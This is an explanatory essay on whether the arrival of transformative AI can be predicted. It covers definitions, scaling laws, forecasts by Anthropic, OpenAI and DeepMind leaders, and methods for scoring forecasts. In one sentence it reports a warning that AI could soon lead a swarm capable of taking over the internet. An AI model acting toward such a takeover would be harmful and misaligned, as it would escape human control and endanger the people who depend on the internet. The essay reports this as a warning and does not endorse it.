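# Can the arrival of transformative AI be predicted? What AI developers foresaw, what surprised them, and why

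## What it means to predict the arrival of transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Companies, governments and researchers try to foresee when it will arrive because data centres and laws take years to prepare. AI developers often describe progress in AI as both expected and surprising. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so in June 2026 in Emily Chang's Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He had watched a graph for some time and concluded that Anthropic would probably become the AI company with the highest revenue and valuation around that time. To Amodei, the fact that this had now happened was unsurprising in one sense, because there was "just a smooth line on the graph", but still surprising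 in another, because real events have so much more detail than a line.

Both halves of the remark can be true because predicting whether an event will happen, when it will happen, and what it will be like are separate tasks. Amodei's graph was useful for predicting whether and roughly when, but it gave little indication of what the event would be like. Even on timing, growth was uneven over shorter periods. Amodei told Chang that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth a year, and that revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 alone, a pace of about eightyfold a year (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81).

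Steady growth can also feel sudden to people who are not tracking it. Suppose a product has 0.01% of a market and its share grows tenfold a year. After two years it has 1% of the market, and few people have noticed it. After two more years it has the whole market.

Amodei recalled this prediction after it had come true and gave neither its date nor a probability, so nobody can score it. The prediction also concerned one company's rank among its competitors, which is much narrower than a change in the whole economy.

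### Transformative AI, AGI and the "country of geniuses"

The term "transformative AI" owes its usual meaning to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a rough definition, AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and then a more detailed one. Under the detailed definition, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

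- It can do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as a technology of surveillance or as autonomous weapons.

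Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but neither strictly implies the other. For example, the description about jobs concerns what AI *can* do at a given price. Such AI might exist for some time before employers changed much, and the rough definition requires the change to actually happen.

That change would have to be very large. Open Philanthropy later found that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had led them to expect something smaller. To show how large a change it meant, it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The shift after the first industrial revolution is far larger than those associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

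Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more familiar term than "transformative AI", but it is defined by what a system can do rather than by its effect on the world. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AI could transform the world without meeting that standard. Karnofsky imagined systems that lack many human abilities but can read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. Conversely, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that a system could pass an agreed test of general ability without immediately affecting the economy.

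AGI is also a poor target for a forecast, as the events of September 2026 showed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, then declared that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither executive named a definition or a test.

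Researchers disagree just as widely. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google considers AGI several years old. In 2023, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced its arrival on the grounds that language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks today's systems still do not qualify because a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet to learn. A 2016 prediction that AGI would come in 2026 would have been three years too late by Agüera y Arcas's standard, about right by Brockman's, and too early by Bach's.

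Amodei considers the term imprecise and laden with hype, and prefers "powerful AI". His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, on separate tasks or together, each thinking and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

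Powerful AI, as Amodei describes it, is a more exact target than AGI, because it includes a quantity and a speed as well as a level of skill. The description still covers only a cause, and Amodei asks separately what would happen in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. He argues that even millions of geniuses would not change the world immediately, because cells grow at a fixed speed, some experiments must wait for the results of others, data may be missing, and clinical trials have legal requirements. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the description mixes ability with power. Whether an AI system orders materials or directs experiments depends on what people permit it to do, so a forecast of powerful AI is partly a forecast of human decisions.

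### Why the arrival may have no single date

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the Manhattan Project, whose success was clear to anyone because a nuclear explosion leaves no doubt that the weapon works. They argue that no threshold of AI ability has special significance, and that people will recognise the important systems only in retrospect.

The industrial revolution had no such moment either. Narayanan and Kapoor note that annual growth during it averaged less than 3%, and that it was extraordinary because the growth continued for decades. According to Open Philanthropy, the eventual transformation may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, although most of its effects on people's lives still lay ahead. A historian could date the revolution by its inventions, by when it became inevitable, or by the rise in living standards, and those dates would be generations apart.

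The "arrival" of transformative AI could mean the day a laboratory finishes training a capable enough model, the day customers can use it, the year in which it could do half of the world's 2016 work for what human workers would cost, or the year in which economic growth visibly speeds up. Two forecasters who expect the same course of events may therefore give dates as far apart as 2028 and 2045.

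The length of time between these dates is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades between ability and economic effect, because electricity, computing and the internet each took that long to spread. In May 2025 they remarked that nobody had yet released a useful AI system for booking travel. By September 2026, according to Fried, OpenAI was showing a video of Astra booking a tennis court while it formatted a legal contract and built a game. Anthropic's tripled revenue also suggests faster adoption than in those historical cases. But neither the video, which demonstrates an ability, nor the revenue, which measures demand, shows a change in the output of the whole economy. Decades may well prove too long an estimate, but the argument that there will be no single date would still hold.

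### From compute to economic change

Knowing how companies make a model helps show what a forecaster can predict. They begin with compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model) and the hardware that supplies it. Fried reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips at a site in Texas, in its largest training run so far.

Most of the early training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. Musser relays Agüera y Arcas's view that this task is special because predicting text well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world.

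Loss is the number for how badly the model predicts. For one word it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer:

loss = −ln(p)

If the model gave the right word a probability of 25%, the loss is about 1.39. At 50% it is about 0.69, and at 100% it is zero. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, which puts the same measure on another scale. A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

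After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training program rewards success, for instance when the model's code passes its tests. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how OpenAI used it to teach an earlier model, o3, to search the web and use tools as it reasons. This training helps turn a model into an agent, which carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

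Researchers compare the results using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. The score can depend heavily on the software around the model. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, agents must work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% on this benchmark with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A forecast that Astra would pass 90% would therefore have been correct only under the second set-up.

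A chain of five links leads from the chips to a transformed economy:

1. More compute, spent on larger models and more training, lowers the loss.
2. Lower loss, together with reinforcement learning, gives models new abilities, though the loss does not reveal which ones.
3. An ability becomes dependable usefulness when the model succeeds so often that checking its work costs less than doing the work.
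4. Dependable usefulness turns into demand as people learn what a product can do, find that they can afford it and get permission to use it.
5. Demand leads to economic change as organisations rearrange their work around AI and new kinds of business become possible.

Much of the quarrel over whether AI progress is predictable arises because people are discussing different links in the chain from AI improvement to its effects. Amodei's case for predictability in *The Adolescence of Technology* rests on the early links. He writes that AI systems have become predictably better at nearly every measurable mental skill as compute and training tasks have increased. Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on the later links, where products, staff training, company structure and law have to change. Improvement could be regular even if its effects are irregular. The two sides disagree mainly about how long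 the last links take, which Amodei's framework puts at years and Narayanan and Kapoor's at decades.

### How to state a forecast and how to judge it

"Transformative AI is coming" is hardly a forecast, because it sets no date by which it could be proved wrong. Karnofsky made a better one in 2016, when he gave a probability of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years (by 2036). His forecast has a deadline and a number, although "at least" leaves the upper end of the probability open.

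A fuller forecast spreads probability over many dates. Its median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance that the event happens before the interval and a 5% chance that it happens after it or never. Because the forecast includes the chance that the event never happens, someone who gives transformative AI only a 40% chance of ever arriving has no median year.

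Summaries of many people's forecasts also need care. Karnofsky discusses a survey in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. For the 10% chance, the median answer was 2024, but the average was 2034 because some respondents named years far in the future. Karnofsky also suspected that most of the answers were off the cuff, with little modelling behind them.

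Two tools serve to judge forecasts once the facts are in. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% occur. Checking this takes many forecasts, so the arrival of transformative AI, a single event, cannot show whether anyone's probabilities for it were well calibrated. The Brier score measures the error of each forecast as

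(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecaster's score is the average over all questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25.

A forecaster can be right that something will happen and badly wrong about when. In an invented example, a forecaster in 2020 estimates when AI will first be able to do a certain office job. Her median is 2040 and her 90% interval runs from 2032 to 2050. She gives the event a 95% chance of happening by the end of 2050 and a 1% chance of happening by the end of 2025. It happens in 2025. On a Brier scale, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score, she gets (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 on the 2050 question and (0.01 − 1)² = 0.98 on the 2025 question. Her average of 0.49 is about twice as bad as the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50% to both. An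 employer who trusted her median and planned to begin retraining staff in 2035 would have been ten years late.

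## What developers predicted and what they later said surprised them

Real forecasts by AI developers are harder to score than the invented one about office work, because few gave both a probability and a deadline, and some are known only from what the developer later recalled. Comparing each dated statement with what the same person said afterwards gives at least a partial check. The record is fullest for Amodei.

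### Amodei's early bet on scale

In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, while working at OpenAI (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, 2026). By his account, he argued in the memo, which he called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", that clever new methods matter little and that about seven things matter a great deal. Five are raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and an objective that stays useful as training grows, such as predicting text or reaching a goal. The other two concern keeping the calculation numerically stable.

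As he summarised it, the memo predicted what would drive progress but gave no date for any result. His memory of when he wrote it is also slightly uncertain. He said GPT-1, OpenAI's first large text-predicting model, had just come out at the time, but OpenAI released it in June 2018. He may have been thinking of OpenAI's internal work on the model.

He was less sure at the time than "the same hypothesis" might suggest. He told Patel that when he first saw the effects of scale in 2019, it was "a 50/50 thing", although he thought even those odds were much higher than other people's. In a March 2025 talk in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he described himself and his future co-founders as among the first to recognise scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which he co-wrote and which was published in January 2020, supports that account.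 It shows that he saw the regularity early, but not when he expected it to produce any particular ability.

In an August 2023 interview with Patel, Amodei said that a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. Models did roughly meet that standard by August 2026, but the standard is loose, and he said only that it could happen, so he would not have been wrong if they had missed it.

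In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that the technology had gone about as he expected, give or take "a year or two here and there". Models had advanced from the level of a smart high school student to that of a college student, and then towards doctoral and professional work. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* considers whether he was changing his account of what he had expected, and concludes that he was not. The 2023 interview supports that judgement. Still, a year or two is a wide margin over three years, because a three-year forecast would count as correct if the event happened anywhere from one to five years out.

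By his own account, Amodei had the general rate of progress about right, but he did admit to one surprise about the technology, "the specific direction of code". In another interview that month, quoted in Hot Air's *More on Our AI Future* (2026), he said that six months earlier he would have expected AI to disrupt entry-level office work first, such as data entry and legal document review, but he now thought software might go even faster.

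### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

The surprise about code is a little odd, because Amodei's boldest short-term prediction was about code. In March 2025 he said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest, and that it might be writing essentially all code within twelve months, or by March 2026.

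Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, concluded in late 2025 that the forecast had not come true, though it called the situation somewhat complicated. It estimated that AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's engineers added to the company's shared codebase, and a larger share of their single-use scripts. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the prediction had come true "at least at some places", naming Anthropic and many of its customers. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes the more cautious claim that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies".

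The forecast was wrong about the world's code, but it probably came true at Anthropic months late. Someone who had expected the same change to take five years would have been much further off.

When Amodei defended the forecast to Patel, he said he had made it "eight or nine months ago", which would be May or June 2025. He had made it eleven months earlier. The error is small and there is no reason to think it was deliberate, but it moves the deadline from September to November or December, when the models were better.

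Patel also questioned what the number measured. Compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's text into instructions for a machine, already write all the lines of software in one sense, and nobody counts that as replacing programmers. Amodei agreed that 90% of lines is a weak criterion. He placed it at the bottom of a ladder:

1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes all of them.
3. AI does 90% of a software engineer's present tasks from start to finish, including testing, setting up computers and writing memos.
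4. AI does all of those tasks.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

The share of code that AI writes can be much larger than the resulting speed-up in an engineer's work. Suppose writing code takes up 30% of an engineer's week, and AI does 90% of that writing instantly. The week's work then takes 73% as long, so the engineer is about 37% faster (1 ÷ 0.73 = 1.37). Redwood reports that some Anthropic employees estimated their own speed-up at 20–40% in 2025, even though Claude was already writing much of their code.

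In a speech that he published as *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the company's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in its first four years. Their useful results may not have grown as much, because code takes little effort to produce once a model writes it.

### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

Anthropic's best-known forecast is for "powerful AI", which Amodei describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In its March 2025 AI policy recommendations to the White House science office, the company said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood knew of no other AI company with an official timeline.

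The strength of the claim has varied between documents. Redwood compared the early versions, and later ones appear in Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* and in Amodei's interviews.

| Statement | Date for powerful AI | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace* | As early as 2026 | "Could", and might take much longer |
| March 2025, Anthropic's blog post about its recommendations | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "We expect" |
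| March 2025, the recommendations themselves | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 | "Could", beside a flat statement that it will come during the presidential term that ends in January 2029 |
| January 2026, Amodei's essay, as Semafor reports it | About two years away | "Could" |
| February 2026, interview that Hot Air quotes | One or two years away, maybe five | "Might" |
| February 2026, interview with Patel | Within ten years | 90% |

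Only the last row includes a probability. Over ten months, the predicted date seems to have moved from early 2027 to about the start of 2028, but an outsider cannot tell whether Amodei changed his mind or gave the earliest plausible date in one place and the expected date in another. Redwood treated the March 2025 version as a prediction with a probability of about 50%.

It then turned "powerful AI" into something people could check. Such a system, on Redwood's reading, should be able to do essentially all of the following:

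- AI research, without human help and at least as fast as people do it;
- the remote work of scientific research and development at almost any single company or laboratory, in most fields;
- the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely.

Redwood would count the forecast as false if AI clearly could do none of these by the start of July 2027. Redwood put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%.

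Redwood's main reason was a trend in time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had measured this on software tasks. If the trend continued to the end of 2026, models would succeed 50% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and 80% of the time on three-hour tasks. Redwood expected models to do worse on the messier work inside a real company. It also thought that models would take a while to gain the last few missing skills, and that powerful AI might arrive a year or more after automated engineering.

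To show how much faster progress would have to be for Anthropic's forecast to come true, Redwood worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. It took the schedule of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and compressed it to about 60% of its length. On this timeline, AI usually succeeds at engineering tasks that take a day in March 2026, two weeks by June, and many months by September. It takes over research engineering entirely in December and the rest of AI research in February 2027. Redwood itself guessed that AI in December 2026 would be about where this timeline put it in March 2026.

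Actual progress by December falls somewhere between the two. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has at least matched Redwood's guess. In mathematics it has gone much further. Amodei's description of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems, and Clark's speech cited AI work on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow and on the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. But in October Clark described AI as contributing to its own development, which is much less than the complete takeover of research engineering that the compressed timeline required two months later. Anthropic's forecast could still come true, but only if progress is very fast in the next few months.

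The prediction's failure would be weaker evidence than its success. If Anthropic gave it a 50% chance and Redwood gave it 6%, success is about eight times as likely on Anthropic's view as on Redwood's (0.50 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 8.3), while failure is less than twice as likely on Redwood's view as on Anthropic's (0.94 ÷ 0.50 ≈ 1.9). Redwood therefore warned against concluding too much from one failed prediction. It wanted to test several predictions for early 2026, but the one about code was the only one it could find from Anthropic.

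### Amodei's change of tone in 2026

In February 2026 Amodei told Patel he was most surprised by how few people recognised how close AI was to the "end of the exponential". In June he was talking about the smooth line on the graph. But in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave the drastic speed of progress since about the summer as one of two concerns that convinced him that companies must slow down.

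Amodei gave an interview to CBS the same weekend. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) quotes him calling that growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down", and the network gave a clip a title to the effect that he had not appreciated how fast AI would progress. *Anthropic'in CEO'su Amodei'den yapay zekanın gelişim hızını kavrayamadığı itirafı* (2026), from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, gives a fuller version of the remark, in which he doubts that he had fully grasped what such rapid progress would be like.

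The clip's title implies that he got the speed wrong, but his fuller remark, like the one he made in June, is consistent with an accurate graph. The essay, however, is about speed. If progress did speed up in the summer, his February verdict may have been correct when he gave it and out of date by September.

He also gave a new warning, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). He said that without a slowdown, AI could within six to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, be capable of leading a swarm that could take over the entire internet. The warning is conditional and concerns what AI could do, so the absence of such an attack by September 2027 would not refute it.

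### Knowing that it would come "one day"

Clark is the clearest example of a developer who expected, in general terms, that AI would reach a threshold. On October 17, 2026, he told economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that he had spent years trying to convince people that AI might "one day" alter national security, change the world's economic course and perhaps gain the ability to build itself, and he said that "the moment has arrived".

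Clark's "one day" can't be scored because it sets no date. He did back a date at least once. Redwood notes that in September 2025 he confirmed that something like the early-2027 forecast was still Anthropic's view. He also told the Bangkok audience that the singularity had begun, meaning a period when AI drastically speeds up science and technology. He took the idea from a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, who was more specific about timing than Clark. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

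People at Anthropic doubted the trend even as the company planned around it. In The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says the exponential continues until it doesn't*, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, recalls that every year the team thought the pace could not last, and every year it did. Her brother describes the progress as smooth and expected and does not mention these doubts.

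### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that within five years programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice. Within ten years they would do assembly-line work and perhaps become companions. In the decades after that they would do almost everything, including making new scientific discoveries. The first prediction came true on time, and AI companions arrived early. But Altman had put scientific discovery, the most important item, more than ten years off, and the mathematical results that Clark cited came about five years after the essay.

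OpenAI's more recent dates are goals as well as forecasts. In late 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced an internal goal of automating AI research by March 2028, and added that the company "absolutely may be quite wrong" about its dates. Redwood could not tell how much of this was prediction and how much was ambition. A goal is hard to score as a forecast anyway, because the company is spending money to achieve it.

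Greg Brockman took a more careful position in a 2018 talk, *Can We Rule Out Near-Term AGI?*, arguing that we could not. This was a useful warning when many researchers thought the idea absurd. But it would have been equally defensible if AGI had taken fifty years, so his belief in September 2026 that OpenAI had reached AGI does not make it a successful forecast.

Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, now part of Google, may have made the forecast that has aged best. In a blog post of December 2009 he gave 2025 as the single most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the average of his probability distribution, which was later because the distribution had a long tail of late dates. He repeated the forecast unchanged in 2011, and in 2023 he told Patel that he still saw a 50% chance by 2028. He also predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI's arrival when it came.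 It is now December 2026, between his two dates, and well-informed people disagree about whether AGI is here. That is an impressive result for a forecast made 17 years ago, although the vagueness of "human-level" helps it.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AGI was probably five to ten years away, or between 2030 and 2035. That fits his description of DeepMind as a twenty-year project that began in 2010, but how models progressed surprised him. In a February 2024 interview with Patel, he said that five years earlier he would have expected models to need another algorithmic breakthrough before they could form abstract concepts, yet large models seemed to learn them implicitly. They had also picked up some understanding of the physical world from text alone.

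### Yudkowsky's argument that there is no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, had argued in October 2017 that people should not count on even this much warning. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* gives two examples. Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi said in 1939 that he was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky reasoned that if the inventors themselves could be so wrong two or three years ahead, a feeling among experts that AGI is decades away is very weak evidence that it is.

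He thought the error arose because researchers judge how far off something is by how hard it would be with their current tools, but whoever eventually succeeds will have better ones. He also described asking a panel of experts to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one said they were confident that no system would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.

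Yudkowsky also drew on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke poured into a room where people were filling in forms. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two actors sat with them and ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm helps because it makes leaving socially acceptable, and that no event in AI will do the same. In his view, there may be many signs that transformative AI is coming, but no moment when everyone knows that everyone else has seen them.

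Because Yudkowsky chose both historical cases for how wrong the inventors were, they do not show how often inventors are right. Wright's remark comes from a speech he gave in 1908, so it too is a recollection. Fermi allowed a 10% chance, which is quite different from calling something impossible. At least one insider, his colleague Leo Szilard, did foresee the bomb, though he did not know the year it would arrive. Szilard had patented the idea of a chain reaction in 1934 and helped write the letter that warned President Roosevelt in August 1939.

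The record in AI is also better than Wright's. The expert on the panel was narrowly right about Winograd schemas, because systems reached about 90% in mid-2019, some months after the two years ended. Amodei's 2023 forecast and Altman's five-year forecast both proved correct, and Legg's has held up well over a much longer period.

The difference may be that these forecasters had a trend to extrapolate, while the Wrights in 1901 had a glider that produced much less lift than they had calculated. Someone who sees a quantity growing at a steady rate can work out when it will reach a target, even while the target still looks far away. Amodei used this point about exponentials to defend his short timelines in a mid-2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, transcribed by The Singju Post. Even so, he called the timing "very hard to predict", particularly for effects on society.

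Extrapolating a trend helps predict only what the trend measures. Altman, who had as good a view of the technology as anybody, made a milder version of Wright's mistake when he believed that scientific discovery was more than ten years away. Amodei's surprise at the order in which jobs would change is similar. Yudkowsky seems to have been too pessimistic about forecasting the general rate of progress, but closer to right about particular breakthroughs. He also looks right that there would be no alarm. When Amodei issued his warning in September 2026, the Associated Press noted that critics had dismissed earlier warnings as attempts to stir up excitement.

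### How much the testimony is worth

People misremember their own forecasts, usually in their own favour. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth showed this in *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975). Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, they asked students for the probability of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards they asked the students to recall their answers. When students believed an event had happened, most remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. A developer who feels in 2026 that the past three years went as expected may sincerely misremember what he expected. Amodei's recorded words from 2023 are therefore better evidence of what he expected than his summary of them in 2026.

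Interviews also favor people whose predictions came true. In 2017 researchers were pursuing many approaches to AI. Some who favored scale now run large companies, and interviewers ask how they knew. Researchers who were as confident in another method, with equally good reasons at the time, do not get interviewed. If a hundred researchers each hold a different strong view, one of them will probably seem to have foreseen the outcome. Amodei's "50/50" is more credible than a claim of certainty would have been, because it allows for some luck.

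The most obvious reason to doubt the developers' statements is their financial interest. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, and a belief that transformative AI is close makes their shares more attractive. Warnings can also attract investors, since a product that might take over the internet would have to be powerful. But commercial interest does not explain everything. Legg published his dates before DeepMind existed. Amodei gained nothing obvious by admitting that he had failed to grasp what the speed would be like, and his call to slow down could reduce his company's sales if governments acted on it. Nor does a financial interest in a forecast determine whether it is true. The prediction about code missed its deadline even though investors had strong reasons to want it to succeed.

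## From compute to abilities: what scaling laws predict and what they miss

The developers who say they saw AI progress coming relied mainly on the finding that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute increases. Outsiders can check this finding without relying on anyone's memory. Researchers have used the curve to forecast the loss of a very large model from much smaller ones, but forecasting what the large model will be able to do has proved far harder.

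### The scaling law for loss

A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a curve. A common version is

L = E + A/C^a

where:

- L is the loss of the finished model.
- C is the compute that went into training it.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Text is partly unpredictable, and even a perfect predictor could not know what name a novelist will give the next character.
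- A/C^a is the reducible part of the loss, which more compute can remove. A sets its size.
- a is the exponent, which sets how quickly the reducible part shrinks.

If a is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part of the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, cutting it by about 11%. If a model has a loss of 2.5 and the floor is 1.5, the reducible part falls from 1.0 to 0.89 and the total loss to 2.39. Another tenfold increase removes about 11% of the remaining reducible part. Halving the reducible part takes about a million times the compute, since 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20.

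The reducible part forms a straight line on a chart where each step along either axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor, and developers extrapolate this kind of line. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that the slope can differ from one range of models to another, so a scaling law that describes one range is not guaranteed to hold in others.

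The exponent of 0.05 comes from the first widely used scaling laws for language models, published in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which Amodei co-wrote. The researchers trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then measured the loss on text they had held back. Some of the trends held over a range of more than ten million to one. A model's shape, such as its number of layers, made little difference if its total size stayed the same. The researchers' formula let the loss fall towards zero, although they acknowledged that the curve must flatten before reaching it.

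Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then fitted a more detailed law to over 400 models, the largest of them with more than 16 billion parameters. It separates the number of parameters, N, from the number of training tokens, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can increase one only by reducing the other. Kaplan's team had advised spending most of any increase in compute on size. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team estimated the best split in three ways, and each time found that size and text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each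 for the same tenfold increase.

They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and more than four times as much training text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier error partly to Kaplan's team using the same training schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they could have been.

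This correction matters as much to a forecaster as the original discovery. The regularity was real in 2020, but the formula described models trained in a particular way. Over the next two years, developers trained most large models on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Anyone who extrapolated from those models would have underestimated what the same compute could achieve in 2022. Better methods and data can always change the curve, and since early 2026 the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster than a fixed law would suggest.

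Fitting a scaling law also takes more care than its simple formula suggests. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied how well models with 4 to 34 million parameters predict the loss of one with 268 million. The results depended mostly on how thoroughly the researchers searched for good training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each model size, no law was visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings. Even with careful tuning, small errors in the fit grow as researchers extend the curve, which limits how far they can extrapolate from small models.

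### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI described a real forecast of this kind in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A model as large as GPT-4 costs too much to tune by trial and error, so the company wanted training methods that behaved predictably at every scale. It trained a series of smaller models, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted their losses with a scaling law that included a floor. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a set of its own code that was not in the training data. The prediction was highly accurate, though OpenAI showed the match only on a chart, without stating the size of the error.

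The company also tried to predict an ability. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law much like the one for loss:

−average of log(pass rate) = α/C^k

It fitted this formula to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

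The method works only on problems that the smaller models sometimes solve, because a pass rate that stays at zero has no trend to measure. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. This makes the result less relevant to breakthroughs, which usually involve something that earlier models could not do at all.

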